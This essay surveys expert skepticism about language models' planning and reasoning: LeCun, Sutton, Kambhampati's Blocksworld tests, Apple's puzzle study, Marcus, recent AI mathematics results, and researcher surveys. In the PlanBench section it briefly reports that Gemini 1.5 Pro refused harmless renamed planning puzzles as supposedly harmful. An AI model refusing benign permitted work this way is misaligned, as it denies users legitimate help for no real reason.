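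Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan the end of a line before writing it, although LeCun had said in 2024 that a language model produces one token after another without planning the answer. They asked the model for the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, they detected the word "rabbit" in its internal activity, and the line it then wrote ended in that word. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

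These internal models can be badly flawed. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi trips in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the map its answers implied had impossible streets, some running over others. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Richens and Everitt's proof about robust agents suggests that a network with a poor map is likely to fail in this way.

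LeCun is wrong if he means that predicting tokens cannot produce any world model or planning, but he has good reason to doubt that it reliably produces accurate ones. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying in an undated interview that he does not understand how people can even think of building agents that cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Coding agents can run a program to see what it does, because a mistake in a draft usually does little harm and is easy to undo, but a self-driving car beside a cliff has to act correctly the first time.

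### What he said language models would not do

LeCun has made several claims that are specific enough to compare with what happened:

| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No text explains that if you push a table, the things on it move too, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn this | Wrong: language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023 |
| 2023 | Training can make errors rarer but cannot eliminate them | Right so far |
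| March 2024 | Language models are not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as calculators | Largely true then, but they now do all of these, though not always reliably |
| March 2024 | Systems that plan their answers will appear in the next few years, but with a design "extremely different" from autoregressive language models | Half right: the first reasoning model came out that September, but it still wrote one token at a time |
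| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Open until 2030, with little sign of it yet |

*自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the posts in which LeCun made the second claim. The first claim is the clearest failure. He was probably right that few texts state the fact about tables, but a network can infer it from other writing about furniture and pushing. The fourth claim matters more to his case. He correctly saw that models needed to use more computation on harder problems, but he expected this to require a new design, and developers instead trained models with the existing design to write more.

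LeCun would dispute the last part. He told Manyika that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and he considers this method a very primitive form of search. If every successful addition means a system no longer counts as a language model, his doubt applies only to a kind of system that the leading companies no longer rely on.

His view of how well language models do mathematics has also changed. In 2024 he listed it among the things they were not good for. In Seoul in October 2026, he said they excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, as IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported. He still expected the next breakthrough to come from world models.

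After the Riemann proof, LeCun posted that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person can. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. One reply, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun would agree, because his point is that people spend those years learning how the world works and machines have no good equivalent. Driverless taxis and recent robots have weakened this argument, but he is still right that machines need far more practice than people do, which is the part of his doubt that has held up best.

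### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton also thinks language models are a dead end, but he favors a different alternative, machines that keep learning from their own experience, and expects them to overtake language models. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that it has no goal in the outside world, so events there can't correct it.

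LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, as he thinks babies do in their first months. In his 2024 slides, he recommended abandoning reinforcement learning except as a correction when a plan fails, because a reward is a single number and gives the machine very little information. Sutton puts reward at the center and doubts that animals learn by imitation. He also would not be satisfied with a machine that learned physics from video and then stopped learning, though LeCun might be.

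Developers already do part of what Sutton wants when they reward reasoning models for correct answers, but this learning normally ends before customers use the model. An agent can save notes about a job, but its weights usually stay the same, so it does not build skill as a new employee would. Researchers could test Sutton's doubt fairly easily by giving an agent and a person the same unfamiliar job for several months and measuring whether the agent improved as much.

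## Kambhampati, Marcus and the Apple study on planning and reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, also doubts that predicting text can teach a machine to plan. LeCun wants to replace language models, but Kambhampati would keep them and have other programs check their output. He had studied planning for decades before his group began testing language models, in the summer of 2022, on the kind of problem used in planning competitions.

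### Plans from memory

In AI, a plan is a list of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and each action must be possible when its turn comes. Suppose a robot hand that holds one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. It has to put B on C first, so a planner must work out how one goal affects the other.

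In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argued that language models contain a lot of knowledge about actions but cannot assemble those actions into plans that work. He thought they did "approximate retrieval", rebuilding, word by word, something like the plans in their training text. A wedding plan produced this way can look convincing because nobody intends to carry it out exactly as written.

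Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, added a theoretical reason for doubt. A language model takes about the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, but some questions in logic need a search that may never end. The theorems on written steps show that this limit is much weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues knew that people prompted models to write out their reasoning, but thought that doing so changed the question.

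### Blocks with the names changed

The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes 600 problems in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks. To separate planning from memory, the group also wrote Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but renames the actions, so that picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb" and stacking it becomes "overcome". A classical planner, which searches systematically through possible actions, does equally well on both versions, but a system that relies on remembered plans about blocks should do much worse on the second.

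These scores, for models that had no worked example to copy, come from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*:

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

The three older language models' scores fit Kambhampati's explanation very well. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the strange names back, it solved only 10 percent of the problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer them on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

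OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, seven months after Kambhampati and colleagues had said that language models can't plan. When they tested it, it solved only 24 percent of problems that needed at least 20 steps. When they made the goal impossible, it correctly labeled the problem unsolvable 27 percent of the time and produced a full plan 54 percent of the time. They described o1 as an approximate reasoner, fundamentally different from earlier models, which they called approximate retrievers. This distinction let them keep doubting ordinary language models, although o1 also writes one token at a time.

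Newer models do much better on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new ones in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave the models no tools and used software to check every plan. They also made a version in which random strings replaced all the names:

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
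|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition, on the problems with ordinary names. Gemini's score fell only 6 percent when random names replaced the ordinary ones, so by Kambhampati's own test it was mostly planning rather than retrieving. Its written reasoning shows that it still recognized four of the eight domains. For example, it worked out that a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid was Sokoban. Recognizing the domains doesn't seem to have helped much, because with random names Gemini solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four.

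Classical planners still have some advantages over language models. They often solve a problem in seconds on a single processor core, while a language model needs far more computing power and energy. One classical planner solved 34 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with Gemini's 16. Classical planners are also much better at finding the shortest plan. Language models are still worse than people at planning from pictures. On the easy puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), which are about how things connect, GPT-6 Astra scored 82 percent on planning and people scored almost 100 percent.

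### Letting another program check

Kambhampati's remedy, which he calls LLM-Modulo, pairs a language model with programs that check its plans:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Checkers test it. One might simulate the actions to see whether each is possible, while another looks for a broken deadline.
3. If the plan fails, the checkers send back what was wrong and the model tries again.
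4. The system releases a plan only when it passes every check.

If the checkers are right, the system never releases a faulty plan, though the model may never produce a good one. Valmeekam and colleagues report that, before o1 came out, language models solved 82 percent of a sample of Blocksworld problems this way.

Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own work. The task was to color the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same color. GPT-4 often failed to recognize a correct coloring it had found by luck, and went on to a wrong one. When a person does the checking and tells a model to try again until the answer is right, Kambhampati credits the person. He compares the model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

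### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple raised a similar doubt about reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules, so they used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 |
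| Checker jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 |
| River crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into given stacks | Depends on the stacks |

Apple's researchers compared models that reason before answering with closely related models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on and off. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored almost zero.

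In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at around eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that as the puzzles approached that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models failed at about the same point even when the researchers gave them a correct procedure to follow.

The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move *n* disks, one moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The table assumes 10 tokens a move, and its last column gives the chance that a model would finish without a mistake if it got 99.7 percent of its moves right:

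| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 98% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

A model's score can therefore collapse between five and ten disks even if it is no worse at choosing each move. LeCun's formula for compounding errors describes this effect, and it fits better here than in most tasks because one illegal move in the final list makes the whole answer wrong. But the formula doesn't explain all of Apple's results. With eight disks, the first mistake usually came at about move 40, much sooner than you would expect from an error rate of 1 in 333. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

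### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most popular reply to the Apple study. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. Alex Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder, and he has corrected some of them. Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, but it could still contain a good objection.

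Lawsen argued that the models had run out of space for their answers. Apple's tests limited them to 64,000 tokens, enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13, and Apple has since dropped the larger cases. But Lawsen now accepts that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. He suggests that they stopped before the limit forced them to, and quotes one that broke off to keep its answer from getting too long. That could explain unfinished answers but not illegal moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that a limit of 30,000 tokens cut short no model's answer to this puzzle.

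He was right about the river crossings. Apple had given the models puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which can't be solved, and had marked them wrong for failing. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only smaller cases, and reply that their models usually failed with just three pairs. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of trips work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

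Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they already knew the answer and were testing the reasoning, like a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand. They added that such programs are probably in the training data. That is a fair reply, since many programming textbooks include this program and the models may be recalling it. But if the question is only whether a computer can solve the puzzle, a model that writes and runs the program has solved it.

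Apple tested models from early 2025. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer ones, which produced many correct plans of over 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps from GPT-5. None of these plans was for the Tower of Hanoi, but models can now complete much longer procedures than those at which the models Apple tested failed.

### Marcus on going beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, saw the Apple study as the latest example of a weakness he had described in 1998. In one of his early examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, such as 1010, which always end in 0. Asked to copy 1011, a person writes 1011, but the network gives 1010 because it was never trained to output 1 in the last position. It learned what to expect in each position instead of the rule "copy the number".

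Researchers call a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is used on a distribution shift. Marcus accepts that networks cope with it somewhat better than they did in 1998, but thinks it is still their central problem. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that nobody would solve physics with systems that fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. People fail at long puzzles too, but he thought this was often because their memory is limited, which doesn't explain the failure of a machine with gigabytes of memory.

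His remedy is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, in which a neural network recognizes patterns and a conventional program with explicit rules does the planning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 study by Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University, who used a version of the Tower of Hanoi to compare two ways of controlling a robot. One was a hybrid, and the other was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best of the networks 34 percent. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had practiced, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the networks never did. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

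This is good evidence that a planner helps with a task that has exact rules. But as Marcus points out, the hybrid was built for one purpose. The failure with four blocks is also less surprising given that four blocks take at least 15 moves and three take at least 7. If every move were equally likely to fail, a robot that succeeded 34 percent of the time with three blocks would succeed only about 10 percent of the time with four.

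Marcus wants a general system that can produce whatever tool a task needs. A coding agent that writes and runs a planner for an unfamiliar puzzle comes fairly close. He called one such agent, Claude Code, genuinely impressive, but said it still made plenty of mistakes and nobody could trust it.

### Proofs that nobody had written

New mathematics is a harder test for the view that models only retrieve, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has found. In June 2025 Marcus cited a benchmark of new programming problems on which models scored zero at the hardest level. A month later, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*.

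In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For almost 80 years mathematicians believed that arrangements much like square grids were about the best possible. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found better ones. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it clearly, and one of their colleagues, Will Sawin, then improved the result. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician later got the public model GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce it. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but advised people to read the fine print.

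In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Timothy Gowers rejected the idea that models are good only at finding counterexamples, such as the unit distance result. OpenAI had by then solved ten major problems. One solution was a proof in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, that Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. But he didn't think models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced a flood of results.

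On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, people had chosen about 4,000 problems and mostly gave the model one prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had not explained its procedure or its failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

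The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that when primes are counted up to larger numbers, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. According to Fortune (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, said in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible nonsense. In August, Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it improved a result on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

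In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might prove it. Claude then found much of the argument itself, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". By supplying a strategy, he contributed more than the people behind the October manuscripts, most of whom supplied a problem and a prompt. He released the proof as Lean code. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that his attempt at a human-readable version ran to over 250,000 pages.

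### Which doubts are left

After these results, it is unreasonable to say that language models cannot reason about new problems. A doubter could reply that they only combine ideas from their training text, and The Algorithmic Bridge notes that Claude doesn't seem to have invented an entirely new kind of mathematics for the Riemann proof. But most mathematicians also work by combining known ideas, and Kambhampati had specifically doubted that models could combine them correctly. Marcus's question about generality is still open. In mathematics, developers can generate endless practice problems and check the answers by computer, and success there may not carry over to subjects where they can do neither.

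Models are also still less reliable than ordinary programs on long routine procedures, though far more reliable than they were in 2025. A model can usually write a program for anything truly routine, so this weakness matters less than the Apple study suggests. It is a more serious problem in long jobs that nobody can reduce to a program, such as running a building project, where each decision depends on what has happened so far.

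The critics' claim that models need outside checkers has held up best. Nobody could have checked the Riemann proof by reading it, and the withdrawn manuscripts show that even OpenAI's strongest mathematical model made ordinary mistakes. Kambhampati's loop of proposals and checks also closely resembles how people now use models with Lean. But Lean can only reject a faulty proof, so it does not explain how Claude found a correct one. Human mathematicians need checkers too, which is why journals have referees.

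A checker also has to test the right thing. In a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician James Maynard warned that people must make sure Lean is proving the statement they meant. Mathematicians can write that statement down exactly, but few people can do the same for a good business strategy or a fair legal settlement, so in such work a person still has to judge the result. That may limit how much of it companies hand over to machines, even where the answers are usually right.

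## What surveys of AI researchers show

To show that many AI researchers share the doubts of Chollet, LeCun, Kambhampati and the other critics, people usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In that survey, 76 percent of respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI.

### What the 76 percent doubted

AAAI (2025) brought together 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks, Etzioni and Kambhampati, for its report on the future of the field. They covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The society also opened a survey on these topics to its whole community, and 475 people responded. Of the respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

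Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76 percent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The 76 percent may be of a smaller group than all 475 participants, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be between about 150 and 260 people.

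The question was about a method and gave no date. A researcher who expected one new idea to produce AGI by 2028 and another who expected it in 2200 could both have answered "very unlikely". The Decoder lists the abilities that the panel found weak or missing: planning far ahead, learning continuously, remembering past events in an organized way, reasoning about causes, and dealing with the physical world. The panel did not say that computers could never have these abilities, and it wrote in its chapter on robots that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that perform as well as people or better.

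News reports often changed the claim. The headline of Ticong's *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (2025) stated that 76 percent of researchers considered AGI itself unrealistic, though the article limited this to existing methods. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as one about large language models, but the question's phrase, "current AI approaches," is broader.

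The phrase is also vague. Reasoning models were just appearing while the panel worked. If one of their successors turns out to be AGI, some respondents will say that scaling worked after all, and others that training models to reason was a new approach. Respondents also estimated the smallest share of symbolic techniques (explicit symbols and rules) that a system would need to reason as well as people, and 62 percent of those who answered said at least half. Their doubt about relying mainly on other techniques looks weaker now that a language model without tools can plan about as well as a leading classical planner.

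### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking researchers for dates since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes, and the dates are when the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance:

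| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

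To get these dates from the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, rather than counting votes for each date. The averaged curve gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks, and a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116 for occupations.

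The two columns of dates contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it was at least 56 years later.

Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody had to notice the contradiction. The people asked about occupations had just estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They probably had harder cases in mind than people asked about "every task". The word "occupation" may also bring to mind licenses and customers who prefer a human, although the question was about what would be feasible. According to Portfolio, the researchers are not sure why the gap is so large.

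In December 2024, AI researchers expected machines to overtake people in 18 years or in 74, depending on which of two questions they were answering. Those answers differ by 56 years, whereas eight years of progress, from 2016 to 2024, moved the date for tasks by only 19. Most researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind and work one out when asked.

Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. The predicted date for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years closer in the year ChatGPT became popular, while the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. Both dates moved closer again in 2024.

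### How many say never

Few surveys ask whether machines will ever match people. An early one, held in 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that 41 percent of the 123 respondents said never, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

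In a poll in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such machines, or ticked "never". The median answer for a 50 percent chance fell between 2040 and 2050. For the 90 percent chance, 16.5 percent ticked "never", but this only means that they would never be that confident. Two people, or 1.2 percent, ticked "never" for the 10 percent chance, which is much closer to saying that such machines will never exist.

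The fall from 41 percent to about 1 percent probably reflects differences in the questions and the people polled, rather than a change of mind. "Every aspect of human intelligence" could include having feelings, while "most human professions" covers only work. Some of the people polled in 2012 and 2013 had also attended conferences on AGI, so they were unlikely to think it impossible.

The cybersecurity news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written AI papers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 3.9 percent (four people) said that nobody could build AGI, and 22.3 percent said that it already existed.

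### A panel that answers again

Most surveys question new people each time, so a change in the results may come from a change in who was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, instead started a panel in 2025 that it is questioning repeatedly over three years. The panel's experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so it is not purely a survey of AI specialists.

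The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 about an AI system that could outperform a very good professional (better than 90 percent of those in the job) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to be on sale to the public, outperform the professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050.

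Combining the two medians, a rough method, gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60 percent chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which would put the even chance in the late 2050s rather than 2050. Strangely, this is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts got for a much harder goal, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panelists are not the people AI Impacts surveyed, and they had to predict what a majority of the panel would accept, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on any single date.

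The remaining 20 percent is the probability that a typical expert gives to all other outcomes, including AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognize. It is not the share of experts who say AGI will never arrive.

Questions about what other panelists will say are easy to misread. When the Forecasting Research Institute released the first results from its LEAP panel, it reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest to what had happened. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

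Experts on the panel are slowly coming to expect more from AI. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent.

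Averages also hide how much experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the panel's 2025 estimates of the chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 80 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

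### Who answers, and who does not

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey did not reply. That matters only if their views differ from those of the people who did. The invitations to the 2022 survey did not mention AGI, risk or dates, so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about those subjects. Most invitees were also offered about $50, though this hardly raised the response rate. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought it implausible that people with one view of AI's risks would be even twice as likely to reply as people with another.

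AAAI's survey is more prone to this problem, because people could see that a set of questions was about AGI before deciding whether to answer it. But the bias would have to be very large to overturn the result. If doubters were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, 76 percent of the answers would mean that 61 percent of the community were doubters. If they were three times as likely, the share would be 51 percent.

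Researchers who reply to surveys differ in some known ways from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average author invited. The surveys also leave out specialists who have given up on AI and no longer publish, like the former researchers in Ward's collection. This makes the field look more optimistic than it would if everyone who has ever worked in it were included.

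People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys. People at these companies have seen models that outsiders have not, but they also have money and reputations at stake. The heads of the companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on the institute's panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that recent events had been closer to the company heads' forecasts.

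Company heads are not typical of their researchers, so this doesn't show how the 19 percent of AAAI's respondents who work in corporate research answered. Suppose only half of them doubted that scaling would be enough. If the people who answered the AGI question were a typical mix of all respondents, about 82 percent of the others must have doubted it. A survey with equal numbers of corporate researchers and others would then have found that 66 percent doubted it, a lower share but still a clear majority.

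### What "many AI researchers doubt" can mean

In early 2025, most of the researchers who answered the question in AAAI's largely academic survey doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. This does not mean they doubted that computers could ever match people. Only about one in 25 respondents took that view in the Cybernews survey, the most recent to ask.

Doubt about current methods may also have become less common. In the same survey, 52.4 percent said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent that current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent that they were enough. The sample was small and the question differed from AAAI's, so the drop from 76 percent is weak evidence of a change.

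Many of those who think AGI needs a breakthrough still expect AGI soon. Of the 103 people, 68 said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. If none of those 19 thought AGI already existed, more than a third of the people who said it needed a breakthrough expected it within five years.

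## How well expert doubts have predicted what machines could do

Surveys show how many specialists hold a doubt, but not how often such doubts have proved correct. That is hard to work out because many doubters never made a prediction that anyone could score. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) presents a method for assessing AI predictions and applies it to five famous cases.

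### Turning an argument into a prediction

They sort predictions about AI into four types:

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | Something will happen by a date | A machine will pass Turing's test by 2000 |
| Scenario | If one thing happens, another will follow | Cheap human-level AI that is easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan | If somebody does this, it will work | Scanning a brain and simulating the scan will produce AI |
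| Issue or "metastatement" | An approach, or the whole field, faces some problem | Nobody will build AI without a new theory of knowledge |

Most of the specialists' doubts are of the last type, which usually has no date and often no clear test. Armstrong and colleagues look for the most reasonable version of such a claim that evidence could refute, even if the person who made it might not accept that version. For example, the thinking behind Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem suggests that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference, although the argument itself puts no limit on what a machine can do.

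The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions, and concluded that running a program is not the same as understanding. He accepted that such a program might behave exactly like a person, but thought AI researchers were crediting simple programs with understanding. From this criticism, Armstrong and colleagues derive a prediction that programs built from labeled symbols, such as SHRDLU, would not lead to AI, and they count it as correct. But they chose it decades later, when they already knew the outcome, so it is weak evidence that Searle could foresee what AI programs would be able to do.

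Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters have these advantages, but people predicting when AGI will arrive have almost none of them. In a collection of 95 such predictions made from 1950 to 2012, the experts' dates were as scattered as non-experts' dates. Over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

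Specialists get constant feedback on what their systems can do now, but much less on their explanations of why the systems fail. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives an example. In 2025 de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and had suspected they were the wrong tool because they produced few new insights. The claim about their performance was probably true. But within about a year, AI systems had undermined the explanation by solving important open problems in mathematics and matching skilled human forecasters on a standard test.

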